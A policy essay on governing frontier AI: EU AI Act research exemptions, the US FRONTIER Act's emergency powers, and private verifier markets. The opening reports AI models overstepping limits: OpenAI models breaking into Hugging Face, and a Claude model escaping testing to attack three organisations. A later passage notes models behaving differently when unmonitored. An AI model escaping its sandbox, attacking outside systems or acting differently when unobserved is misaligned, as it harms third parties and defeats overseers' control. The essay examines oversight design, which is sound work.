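A developer may also be able to avoid a law if its work counts as research, a question now in dispute in Europe. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the report that Constantin relayed.

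The Commission has confirmed the requests, but plans for formal investigations have only been reported. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January, while the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when the company starts using the system internally, but he says whether the Act covers internal use is an open question.

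The Act also exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a model also meant to improve a product is not solely for research. He suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, which counts research as scientific if it is small in scale and done under controlled conditions. That test would not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because a model that has broken into other organisations' computers was not under controlled conditions. Pistillo admits that the test may not suit AI, since some purely scientific projects are enormous.

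Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. The experts' argument doesn't show that either company called its work research to escape the Act, which remains conjecture.

If the Commission loses, developers will learn that they can delay coming under the Act by prolonging a model's testing. They often test models with some safeguards switched off, so this could extend a dangerous stage. But a narrow exemption could lead some academics to keep their models private, which would make their results harder for others to check. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns them that publishing a model may cost them the exemption.

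### Moving abroad or to open models

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) contrasts AI developers with banks, which can't easily leave a country because they need its charters, deposit insurance and central bank. He writes that an AI developer that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". This is conjecture, and he names no developer that has done so.

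A developer could not escape the AI Act just by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers foreign companies that sell models in the EU. The developer would also have to give up its European customers. In 2024, Meta withheld its next models for handling both images and text from the EU, saying that regulation there was unpredictable, although its dispute was mainly about data protection.

Users can move more easily than developers. In spring 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools to bypass the block increased.

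Users who lose access to a closed model can download an open one. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, so restricting closed models may delay criminals only briefly. The delay does little good unless hospitals use it to repair their software.

A developer might also release its model openly in the hope of escaping supervision, though this is conjecture. Present European law gives it little reason to do so, because the exemption for open models doesn't cover those that pose a systemic risk, and the developer would still have its main safety duties after giving away its product.

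### Military competition between governments

Maxwell Tabarrok expected governments to restrict civilian AI while racing to arm themselves, so he predicted that dangerous uses would speed up relative to useful ones. The EU AI Act partly fits his argument because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

But speeding up military AI relative to civilian AI may do no harm. Suppose a country has 100 civilian AI projects and 10 military ones, and regulation halves the civilian number. The military share rises from 9% to 17%, but there are still 10 military projects. The country has lost the benefits of 50 civilian projects, but its weapons are no more dangerous. Regulation would make them more dangerous only if it increased military work, perhaps by freeing engineers and chips for the armed forces.

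American policy since 2025 fits Tabarrok's prediction poorly. As Koonin recounts, the Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's AI order and tried to override state laws. It issued the June 2026 order only after Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The desire to stay ahead of rivals seems to have made the government less willing to regulate companies.

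The same government held back civilian models that summer. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that were sometimes at odds. The Pentagon was also demanding AI for any lawful use, so Tabarrok was right that a state can restrict civilian AI while seeking military AI.

Koonin expects countries to sign treaties limiting AI development and break them when the limits become a burden, as many have done with limits on greenhouse gases. The temptation would be stronger with AI because it brings military power. Authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies visibly complied, so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries whose conduct worries him least. He argues that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant but can't tell from outside whether a computer is training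 an AI model or forecasting the weather.

His example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on rented computers. Training a frontier model takes far more equipment and electricity, so it is easier to detect. In a companion paper from the same institution, the historian Niall Ferguson says he thinks the danger is serious enough to justify a rapid move towards arms control between the United States and China.

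Koonin supports some oversight. He wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to show them to a government body in confidence. He also supports narrow international agreements, for example against using AI to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons.

How much a domestic rule weakens a country's military position depends on what the rule delays. Suppose a country leads its rival by 90 days and requires 30 days of tests. If the tests delay training, the country may lose a third of its lead, but if they delay only public release, the developer and the armed forces can use the model in the meantime and the lead need not shrink. A government worried about its rivals will therefore prefer to regulate releases, even though this does not reduce the dangers of internal use.

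### Side effects of doing nothing

Society changes even when a government passes no rules. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), people discussing internet safety in the early 2000s talked about problems such as identity theft but missed the internet's larger effects on politics, including its role in the Arab Spring uprisings.

The essay predicts that AI will change institutions in similar ways. It cites research on the nineteenth century, when railways and telegraphs let American politicians keep watch on distant officials, which helped the federal bureaucracy grow. AI could make surveillance much cheaper. Constitutional rights would limit the government's use of this surveillance more than they would limit companies' use, so power might shift towards companies. A government that felt threatened might then impose harsh controls. Like many of the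 warnings about regulation, these are conjectures about a distant outcome.

Anyone who counts the side effects of a rule should also count the side effects of having no rule. Suppose that a rule prevents $100 million of direct harm and $30 million of indirect harm, but causes $60 million of harm through people's responses to it. The rule is worth $70 million, but someone who ignored the indirect harm of doing nothing would value it at only $40 million.

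Some rules have beneficial side effects. In the 1970s the US government made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, mostly because they burned less leaded petrol. This was only partly a side effect, because the government was also limiting lead to protect health.

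AI developers might gain from a safety rule, as the two companies did under the strict pair of minimums. If a rule required them all to give the safety guarantee that Anthropic dropped, Anthropic could restore it without falling behind the other developers the rule covered. The benefit would be smaller if foreign developers could ignore the rule and take their customers.

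## Rules for an AI agency that do not rely on good officials

*The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) describes two ways people have hoped to keep conflicting interests from ruining a society. Either people become morally better, or they stay as they are and live under rules that limit what each may do to the others. Brennan and Buchanan worked on the rules because they thought moral improvement had a dubious record, though they didn't call it a worthless aim.

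The rules for an AI agency should set out what officials may do, for how long, and who can overrule them, before anyone knows who the officials will be. The rules should give tolerable results even if the officials are selfish, although excellent officials might have done better without these limits.

### Planning for officials who are worse than average

Suppose each official at an AI agency can abuse their power by anything from 0 to 10 units, and the harm they do is the square of the abuse. Half of them abuse it by 0 units and half by 10. The average abuse is 5 units, which would cause 25 units of harm. But half the officials cause no harm and half cause 100 units, so the expected harm is 50. A legislator who planned for the average official would underestimate the harm by half. To estimate it correctly using a single hypothetical official, she would have to assume about 7.1 units of abuse.

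In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan made this argument with monopolies. Half of their monopolists charge the most profitable price, and the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. In the earlier market for frontier models, where a unit costs $20, the first group would charge $60 and the second $20. If they all charged the average price of $40, society would lose $200 in each market. But society loses $800 in each market with a profit-maximizing monopolist and nothing in the others, for an average of $400.

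This argument supports designing rules for an official who is worse than average, but not necessarily the worst imaginable. Suppose harm grows with the square of abuse, and one official in a hundred abuses 10 units while the rest abuse none. The expected harm per official is 1 unit, the same as if every official abused 1 unit, which is ten times the average abuse and a tenth of the worst. Brennan and Buchanan thought something close to the purely selfish model could be justified, but how close depends on how many bad officials there are.

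It also depends on harm rising faster than abuse, which they derived from downward-sloping demand. People give up their least valuable purchases first, so each further restriction harms them more. This seems plausible for an agency that delays AI models. Customers can use last month's model if the agency holds a new one back for a week, but if it holds all new models back for a year, hospitals and laboratories start to lose things they badly wanted.

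Brennan and Buchanan gave two further reasons for pessimism. First, a few selfish people can make the others behave selfishly in self-defence, much as in Leeson's model of two politicians. Second, they expected public office to attract those who most want power over others, because those people will fight hardest to get it. Similarly, if a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be whoever meant to exploit it most. The second reason is less certain than the arithmetic, since the Indian and Danish dice experiments gave opposite results.

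### When too little power is the danger

Rules written for knaves also bind good officials. Suppose a law limits every official in the first example to 4 units of power. The bad half now cause 16 units of harm each instead of 100, so expected harm falls from 50 to 8. But the limit also causes harm if one good official in ten meets an emergency that takes 10 units of power to stop. If the damage is the square of the shortfall, being 6 units short causes 36 units of damage. Averaged over all officials, this adds 1.8, which brings expected harm to 9.8, so the limit is still clearly worth having.

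Now suppose the damage from a shortfall is a hundred times greater, because the emergency is an AI model that is helping someone spread a disease. The limit then adds 180 units of expected harm to prevent 42, so the legislator should leave the officials with their full power, even though half of them will abuse it.

Brennan and Buchanan's arithmetic still works in the second case, but it no longer favours tight limits on officials' powers. They assumed that the worst outcomes come from officials who do too much. Someone who thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe also has to allow for an official who would have stopped it but lacked the authority. The harm from too little authority may grow as quickly as the harm from too much, or more quickly.

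A legislature can partly avoid the choice by setting tight limits on ordinary decisions and granting wide powers in an emergency. Officials then have a reason to call ordinary situations emergencies, so the law has to restrict who can declare one and how long it lasts.

### Whether rules can bind the people who apply them

Anthony de Jasay, an economist and political philosopher, shared much of Buchanan's economics, including his interest in how politicians respond to incentives. But according to Econlib's summary of their disagreement, he thought it wishful to believe that a constitution could restrain a state. A majority that wants to escape a rule will amend it or find judges who reinterpret it. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't help much, since the people who want the change can win the missing votes by offering favours.

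De Jasay also rejected Buchanan's hope that uncertainty about how each rule will affect them would lead people to agree on general rules. He thought people could estimate the effects well enough. If a rule will probably move money from one group to another, it is the same to those groups as a gamble on the money itself, and they will quarrel over it in the same way.

De Jasay's argument is even stronger against a statute than against a constitution, because Congress can repeal a statute by an ordinary majority. But a limit that can be broken can still deter some officials by making abuse slower, more public or more expensive. One reader of the Econlib article replied that most citizens of constitutional states don't have to fear arbitrary treatment by their rulers, which is unusual in human history. Another reader cited research finding that a constitution's wording affects how well governments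 comply with it. De Jasay said he would be happy if Buchanan turned out to be right.

A third reader thought the weakness of the American system was the federal government's power to judge the limits of its own authority. His remedy was a body with its own interest in stopping the government, rather than an impartial one. This suggests testing any rule about an AI agency by asking who would lose something if officials broke it, and whether that person could do anything about it.

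### What officials could do under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American draft is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license private verifiers. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions and gives it a long list of duties. Under that line, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill sets no fixed term and gives no protection against dismissal, so an Under Secretary who annoyed the Secretary could expect to lose the job.

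Under the bill, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, but she couldn't lower them. This rules out the kind of expansion that Ball feared from California's Frontier Model Division. But if better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with less computing, she couldn't extend the law to that developer.

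Under the bill, developers would hire the people who check them. A company with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough. A developer could not make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the crudest form of bribery, but an auditor would still lose its fee if the developer hired a more lenient one the next year.

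The verifiers would accept a developer's precautions if those precautions ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this standard, somebody has to estimate the benefits, which requires knowledge that Hayek thought was scattered among the users. A standard that only capped the risk would require less guesswork, but it might block a model whose benefits justified the risk.

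The strongest power belongs to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There are several stages:

| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination | At most 45 days | The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks |
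| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days | A federal court in Washington |
| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time, with no limit on renewals | The same court |

The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer before issuing a provisional order and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

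These restraints are serious, and tighter than those on the informal restrictions of June 2026, but a selfish Secretary would still have some discretion. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, these definitions require the Secretary to find that a risk exists now, which is easier than finding that a disaster is near. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but can ignore her advice.

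Another clause could discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for technical assessments. The Secretary must prepare an assessment before making a finding, but only if methods for one have already been published, so a Secretary who never publishes any never has to do the assessment. A drafter who expected a self-interested official would probably have required the Secretary to publish methods first.

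The bill's most interesting restraint is on the rest of the government. An emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried another way. This rule might have covered the export controls that officials used against Anthropic's models in June, but probably not the Pentagon's supply chain label, because the Pentagon's stated worry was that Anthropic might limit what Claude would do for the military. An official could therefore try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, as de Jasay would have predicted, and a court would have to decide what the real reason was.

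### Trahan's revision and two other proposals

Trahan's November revision of the bill would create an Office of AI Security, have the government assign evaluators to developers, let officials issue corrective orders, and preserve state laws stronger than the federal one.

An office would be harder to ignore than one Under Secretary, because it would have staff and files that outlast whoever leads it. Whether it could resist the Secretary of Commerce would depend on who could dismiss its head and cut its budget.

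Assigning evaluators to developers meets the main objection to the July text, because evaluators can't win business by being lenient if developers don't choose them. However, it moves the opportunity for favouritism from the developer to the official, who could send a gentle evaluator to a friend and a hostile one to a critic. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would prevent both. But it would sometimes send a biology expert to test a model's hacking ability, unless the agency kept a separate list for each danger.

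*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines the two methods. Developers would choose accredited verifiers, but the government would also assign them audits and examine them itself. If a company's chosen verifier kept finding fewer problems than the assigned auditor, officials would have a reason to investigate. Paying for both the verifier and the auditor would cost more than paying for one.

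Corrective orders give officials a milder option than suspending a model. This probably makes intervention more proportionate, because officials who can only suspend a model may do nothing about a moderate danger. It also makes intervention easier, so officials could routinely use corrective orders to press a developer on matters unrelated to safety. A legislature that accepts the worst-case argument would want officials to give reasons for corrective orders and developers to be able to appeal them, as with suspensions, since officials would use corrective orders most.

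The July text, however, would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

The Ban Superintelligence Act would have a new department issue permits. A flat prohibition leaves officials little discretion, but permits restore it, because each one requires a decision about a particular applicant and might be worth billions of dollars to that applicant. Permits also change what happens if officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can carry on unless the Secretary acts, but a developer that needs a permit has to wait until an official grants one. An official who fears blame can then block a developer by not acting on its application.

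Banning an activity by default and requiring a permit for it is right if the activity is so dangerous that almost nobody should do it, but harder to defend if most applications are harmless. Stigler would add that companies with permits will soon try to influence who else gets one. A permit system designed on the assumption that officials are selfish would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a court to hear appeals from rejected applicants.

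The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, and an outline can easily leave out details like the sentence in the FRONTIER Act that gives the Secretary control over the Under Secretary. For Buchanan's purposes, that sentence is one of the most important in that bill.

### Limits on what an agency may decide

Legislators can bind an agency in several ways, each with a drawback. A narrow mandate makes the agency less dependent on competent officials, since they need to know less, and on benevolent ones, since an official with one job has fewer favours to trade. The FRONTIER Act is fairly narrow. It covers only certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

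The drawback is that harms outside the mandate go unaddressed. Suppose a model helps criminals carry out a thousand thefts of $10 million each. The total loss is $10 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Officials would have to leave these thefts to other laws or stretch the meaning of "incident" to cover them, and they could later stretch it again for bad reasons.

General rules that name no company are also meant to replace trust in officials' benevolence, by stopping officials from rewarding friends and punishing critics. If every developer above a certain size must report a stolen model within 72 hours, an official has little chance to spare one and harass another. But so few companies are at the frontier that a legislator can target particular ones without naming them. For example, a revenue threshold set between the second and third largest developers would cover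 only the top two.

General rules also fit individual cases badly. If one developer's model has a dangerous flaw and four other models don't, a general suspension stops all five to deal with one. This is why the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have to name a developer and a model. Naming them creates a risk of favouritism, which the Act's deadlines and hearings are meant to limit.

### Expiry dates

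An expiry date on a rule makes officials look at the evidence again. It mainly guards against the assumption that an intervention will have no side effects, because by the time the rule expires people will have seen how companies responded. It also helps if officials misjudged the danger, as they easily could with models that change every few months.

The bill has not used expiry dates consistently. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July text has no such limit. Its restriction on all fifty states would therefore last until Congress repealed it, even though an order restricting one company would lapse after 90 days. Supporters can say that companies need to know which law will apply to them in five years. But if the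 federal agency proved captured or incompetent, the states would have to wait for Congress to let them act.

Expiry dates also carry risks. A model may still be dangerous on day 91, and a busy or distracted Secretary could miss the renewal date. A developer can lobby against each renewal, four times a year. Renewal may also become a formality, with officials copying the previous quarter's finding. Requiring a new finding based on current facts is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone reads the findings critically.

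### Reasons and courts

Requiring officials to publish their reasons makes it harder for them to act on bad ones. This requirement mainly addresses the risk that officials are not benevolent, but it also helps when they lack competence, because an outside expert who sees the reasoning can point out a mistake. Written reasons also give judges evidence of motive, as they did in the Pentagon case.

Later officials can learn from this to write blander reasons. Publishing reasons can also be dangerous. If the government restricted a model because it had found a weakness in widely used encryption, a full explanation would help attackers. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove sensitive details from a published order if the Secretary explains what kind of material was removed and why. The Act requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The public might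 therefore never hear from the government about a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days, although Congress would know.

Employees can also provide information about officials and companies. The bill lets anyone report a safety incident confidentially, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules.

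Court review lets developers challenge orders, and they have a strong interest in resisting unjustified ones. It passes the test suggested by Econlib's reader better than most of the other instruments. But it still relies on judges, and the FRONTIER Act limits their power. They could consider constitutional objections to the Act at any time, but could not review whether a provisional order was justified until a final order replaced it. They could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so a Secretary with a plausible but mistaken argument would usually win. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

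If the danger is real, these limits protect the public, because a developer couldn't keep a dangerous model running just by filing a lawsuit. But if an official invents the danger, the developer could lose 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. In a market where the leading developer changes often, that delay alone may give an unfriendly official most of what they wanted.

Deadlines restrain officials who would rather delay than refuse. OpenAI proposed a deadline in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed. If the agency missed it, developers could release their models. But an agency with too few staff would then let models through untested, and a developer could make this more likely by submitting several models at once or by lobbying Congress to keep the agency small. A safer version would let a late agency extend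 the deadline once, for a stated reason and a fixed number of days.

### Later jobs and independent money

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but does not limit where the agency's officials may work afterwards. Without such limits, the agency relies on officials not to favour possible future employers, which is the most familiar form of the assumption of benevolence. The evidence on SEC lawyers suggests that banning all later private work might remove a reason for officials to be tough. A narrower rule could bar evaluators from joining any developer whose model they had tested in the past year, which would deal more directly with the kind of favouritism seen among patent examiners.

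Even the narrow rule would lead some good candidates to refuse a job at an AI agency. An evaluator who has tested every frontier developer's models would be unable to join any of those developers for a year after leaving, and they are the employers who value her skills most. The agency could avoid losing this expertise by paying evaluators during the waiting period, as some private firms do with departing staff.

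Independent funding protects an agency from legislators who want to use its budget as a threat or a reward, as they did in Ball's story about the teachers' unions. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only enough to run the registration system. The agency would depend on Congress for the rest of its budget. A general levy on developers would be steadier and would make the people who create the risk pay for supervising it.

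If an AI agency is funded entirely by an equal levy on four companies, losing one costs it a quarter of its income. Its head might hesitate before doing anything that could drive a developer abroad or out of business. Niskanen would also warn that an agency that can charge whatever it spends has no reason to spend less. Legislators could reduce both problems by fixing the levy for several years and having the Treasury keep any surplus and cover any shortfall, so that the agency's income doesn't depend on how any one company is doing.

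### Gathering information before issuing licences

An agency can start by collecting reports and running tests, and gain the power to license models only after it has shown that it can tell dangerous ones from safe ones. Legislators then do not have to assume that the agency is competent. Carpenter and Ezell recommended something similar based on the history of drug regulation. Starting this way also lets legislators see how officials behave while the officials can do little damage. If officials leak a developer's secrets or lose its reports, Congress can decide not to give the agency more power.

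The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers would normally send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. But the Secretary's emergency power would take effect before this reporting system had to be in place, and the reverse order would be more cautious. The power has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and the first safety frameworks would be due after a year. For the first few months, the Secretary could shut down a model while knowing little more about it than officials do now.

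That sequence makes sense if an emergency might come in those months. A compromise would be to grant the emergency power at once but let it expire after, say, two years unless Congress renewed it. By then legislators could judge from the Secretary's orders whether the power had been too weak, too strong or held by the wrong official.

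## Dividing oversight among private bodies, states and courts

Rules can limit how officials use an AI agency's powers, but they do little about an agency that never looks for a danger. If no other body has the job, nobody else will look. Several proposals therefore split the work among private companies, state governments or anyone with grounds to sue, so that the public depends less on any one of them being honest or well informed.

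### Ball's market in private regulators

Dean Ball objected to a central AI regulator partly because it would have a monopoly. In his 2025 paper, Ball proposes that developers choose among competing private regulators:

1. A legislature creates a commission of technical officials and outside appointees. The commission licenses private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry, but has no broad power to write rules.
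2. Each private body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate picks a body, which then audits it every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws it.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of any that neglects its work.

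Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to attack a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal, if he were identified, but could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. It could sue the developer if the model had escaped from the developer's own tests and attacked the hospital. Ball also suggests a weaker version that gives full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage.

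Developers will be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when a private body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $50 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $2 billion. The developer then gains from leniency only if the body has less than a 2.5% chance of losing its licence each year.

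But that chance depends on whether the commission is willing to revoke a licence. If one lenient body had certified every leading developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, and the companies would lobby hard against it. A developer may therefore feel safest with a lenient body that its rivals also use. A legislature could make the threat of revocation more believable by limiting how much of the industry one body may certify.

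Ball's plan needs a commission willing to punish private regulators, but it doesn't need those regulators to be benevolent. It also needs less technical skill inside government, since Ball expects private bodies to adopt new tools faster and to attract donors if Congress provides little money. The main side effect is that developers with legal protection from lawsuits over misuse have little reason to do more than their certifiers ask, so they may miss any danger their certifiers miss.

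### Governments set the goals

Ball drew on a proposal for regulatory markets by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, every developer covered by the law must hire a private regulator, and the government sets the goals.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives examples of such goals. Self-driving cars might have to crash less often than human drivers do. An AI model might have to make it no easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it already is with existing tools. Private regulators would decide which tests and precautions achieve the goal, and the government would license those regulators according to whether their methods work.

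Under many current rules, companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield wants elected governments to decide that, and private regulators to work out how to measure the risk. Neither governments nor developers can yet measure it reliably. Ball leaves more to the private bodies. His commission would judge their technical ability, and lawmakers might add numerical targets once they had data on real harms.

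Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge a private regulator by counting them, as it could with car crashes. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, a careless regulator's clients have a 2% chance, and the government initially thinks a regulator is equally likely to be either kind. After five years without a catastrophe, it should still think there is about a 48% chance that the regulator is careless. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from the regulator.

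### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study what would make private regulators careful. It simulates 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that tend to copy whoever is doing better, while a government decides how to pay the regulators. A regulator can spend money on good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. The companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to cut corners.

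In the case that matters most, companies behave safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one. Suppose good tests cost a regulator $1 million for each company it oversees, and the government's payment is $1.2 million. The regulator's profit per company, in millions of dollars, depends on what the government pays for:

| The government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
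| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditionally | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Unconditional payment fails because a careless regulator collects the same money without paying for tests. A bounty for each unsafe company also fails, because a careful regulator deters its companies from unsafe behaviour, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies went back to cutting corners. Only the third scheme, called "vigilant incentives", rewards a regulator for deterring bad behaviour.

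Even under that scheme, if companies cut corners whatever the regulator does, the regulator loses money on good tests at the payment the researchers chose. The researchers also assume that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses an unsafe company. If it finds out only some of the time, a careless regulator often keeps its payment. With the numbers above, a regulator earns more by being careful only if the government discovers more than five sixths of the misses. Raising the payment to $5 million would lower that threshold to one fifth, but the scheme would cost the public more than four times as much.

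Bova and colleagues found that regulatory markets balanced safety against excessive caution better than direct government regulation did. But as they acknowledge, the markets still need a government that watches AI companies closely. An agency like the UK AI Security Institute could do this by retesting a sample of the models that private regulators have approved.

### Checkers whose clients pay them

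Under either Ball's plan or a regulatory market, the checker could get all its income from the companies it checks. Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and a bank that disliked a rating could try another agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

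The rating agencies' incentives were only part of the problem, because the agencies had also misjudged how far house prices could fall. Ball relies on competition, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained business from the two leading agencies, the leaders' ratings of company debt became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

Supporters of AI audits often reply that an auditor has a reputation to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* mentions Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The collapse probably frightened other auditors, but fear of such a collapse had not protected Enron's investors. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit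 work.

The FRONTIER Act would ban making an auditor's pay depend on the result of its audit, but auditors would still want clients to rehire them. An auditor that charges $5 million a year and expects to keep a client for ten years risks $50 million in fees if it reports something the client wants hidden.

Audits can improve a great deal when the audited firm no longer chooses or pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state regulator. Some factories were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. In 2013 the researchers reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the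 limit, and that the factories polluted less. The benefit might be smaller for AI, because chimney smoke is much easier to recheck than how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

Testing frontier models is also expensive, which can make even a non-profit evaluator dependent on developers. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. A developer that can refuse to pay for more has some control over how thoroughly anyone investigates it, though the payment doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

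### Private verifiers in state law

By December 2026 four states had acted on private verifiers, though only Illinois had required developers to use one:

| State | Stage reached in 2026 | What it provides | Must developers take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | Signed in April | A study of how the state might set up a system of verifiers | No |
| Connecticut | Passed by the legislature in May | A pilot with up to five verifiers | No |
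| Illinois | Signed in July | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes |
| California | Signed in September | Criteria for official verifiers by 2028, and a register of AI auditors | No |

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive versions. In an early one, the attorney general would have chosen private certifiers. If someone sued a certified developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption.

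The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. Verifiers may take money from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

California has thus kept the verifiers but removed most of the incentive to hire one. People harmed by AI can still sue, but a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to request one. BSA, a software industry group, still called a single-state scheme premature after amendments in August removed a proposed commission and state safety standards. Connecticut offers developers a little more. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verifiers, says verified companies there would get "evidentiary support" if sued. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when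 he wrote his paper.

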